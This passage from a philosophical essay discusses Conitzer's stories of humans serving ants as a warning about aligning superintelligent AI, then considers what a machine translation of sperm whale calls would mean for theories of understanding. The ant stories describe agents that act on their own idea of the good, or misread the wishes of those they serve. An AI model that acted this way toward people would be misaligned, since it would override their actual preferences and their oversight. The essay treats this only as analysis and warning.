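That check works because a whale can accept or refuse the squid, but it wouldn't work if the whale had no idea what we were offering. The computer scientist Conitzer explores this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. Conitzer tells seven short stories about how this might go, each written as a memoir by one of the humans.

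In the first story, people build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the people carry on with these tasks because they have never studied anything else. In another story, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms, release them beside the colonies, and kill them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain to them afterwards what an anteater farm was.

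Later stories try to avoid such disasters by limiting what people may do. In one, people who may only give the ants information can tell them where food is but can't explain infection. When people may act only in ways that ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another story, people may do anything except change the ant hill. They fill Mars with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, and never find out whether the ants would have liked to live somewhere else.

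Finally, people set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything people do. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel near the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop.

The antifungal and the spaceship pose different problems. Ants have no concept of an antifungal, but if they want anything, they want their colony to survive, and the antifungal would help it do so. People are often in the same position. The traveller can want to reach her gate without knowing how the shuttle train works. With the spaceship, though, nothing ants want determines whether they would like to see other colonies speeded up. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because ants that could understand the choice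 would no longer be ants as we know them. If the Council simply aimed for as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

The Council's members could still have this problem even if they were brilliant, read the ants correctly, and were entirely devoted to them.

Conitzer means the story as a warning about superintelligent AI, not present systems. Such an AI would be to us roughly as we are to ants. The comparison is weaker if machines can explain our options to us, because people can't explain things to ants. A patient can choose an operation without knowing any surgery if the surgeon can tell her what her life will be like afterwards. Conitzer considers whether people could always follow such explanations with enough effort and help, but isn't confident that they could. People still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics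 after a century of studying it.

Cappelen and Dever describe how an unfamiliar concept might arise. Suppose an AI system searches everything from hospital records to the weather to find out why people in a town are dying younger. It finds a pattern that links some patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure, but no human word or phrase picks out what they have in common. People could look for their own nearest concept, which would give them part of the idea, or they could try to learn the new one. They could easily invent a word, "gloobish", and define it as whatever makes the machine's red light flash. But someone who knew only this about gloobishness couldn't say how much she would give up to have less of it. She would first need to learn what it did to people, and then she could probably tell the machine what she wanted.

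### What a whale translation would change

If a machine one day translates sperm whale calls and experiments with the whales confirm the translation, this would be poor evidence about how well machines understand what people want, since we can already test that directly by asking people what they wanted. It would matter much more to some philosophical positions on whether algorithms can understand than to others.

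Searle's Chinese room argument would apply to whale translation without any changes. The man in the room could follow rules for turning codas into English as easily as rules for answering questions in Chinese, though he would be able to read the English he produced.

Bender and Koller would have more to explain if the machine had learned only from recordings and English text, because the form of the codas would then have carried enough information for an English reader to find out what the whales were communicating. They could reply that the reader supplied the meaning by already knowing English. But then an octopus with its own language might have used it to translate the messages on the cable, as long as octopuses and islanders had enough in common to talk about. The argument would still apply to a learner that didn't already have a language.

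Haugeland's defenders could say that a machine may describe a whale's feelings correctly without ever having had them, as they already say about human feelings. But they would find it harder to explain how the machine succeeded. When a chatbot handles a story about embarrassment well, they can say that it relies on human writers who have been embarrassed. That explanation would be weaker for sperm whales, because no writer has lived as one. It wouldn't be wrong, though, since the machine would still have got its English and its sense of what is plausible from people.

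Successful translation of whale calls would most challenge people who think that nobody can share a concept without sharing a form of life. Sandis holds this view and regards claims that AI will translate animals as far-fetched. If whales responded to the machine's calls as they do to one another's, across many situations, then either we share more of a whale's life than we thought or translation requires less sharing than Sandis supposes. This result would not count against Wittgenstein if Schroeder is right about the lion remark, because we might have an excellent translation and still find the whales baffling.

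Functionalists would want to know how the machine did it. They wouldn't say it understood whales if it only matched codas to sentences in a fixed list. They would be much more impressed if it kept track of which whales had noticed a ship, and changed both its translations and its predictions when another whale noticed it. People who judge understanding by ability would ask what else the machine could do with what it had learned, such as predict what a whale would do if the ship turned away.

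On Davidson's view, if we could interpret whales, we would learn mainly about the whales. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, he held that only creatures in communication with others can think. He also held that we can interpret only a speaker whose beliefs are coherent. If we could interpret whales in his sense, we would therefore have strong evidence that they have beliefs, whatever we decided about the machine.

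Understanding whales might also change how people treat them. Lori Marino, who founded the Whale Sanctuary Project, told Nautilus that it could make their best interests much clearer. César Rodríguez-Garavito, a law professor at New York University, thinks the case for protecting them in law would be stronger if scientists showed that whales express alarm and suffering at the noise of ships.
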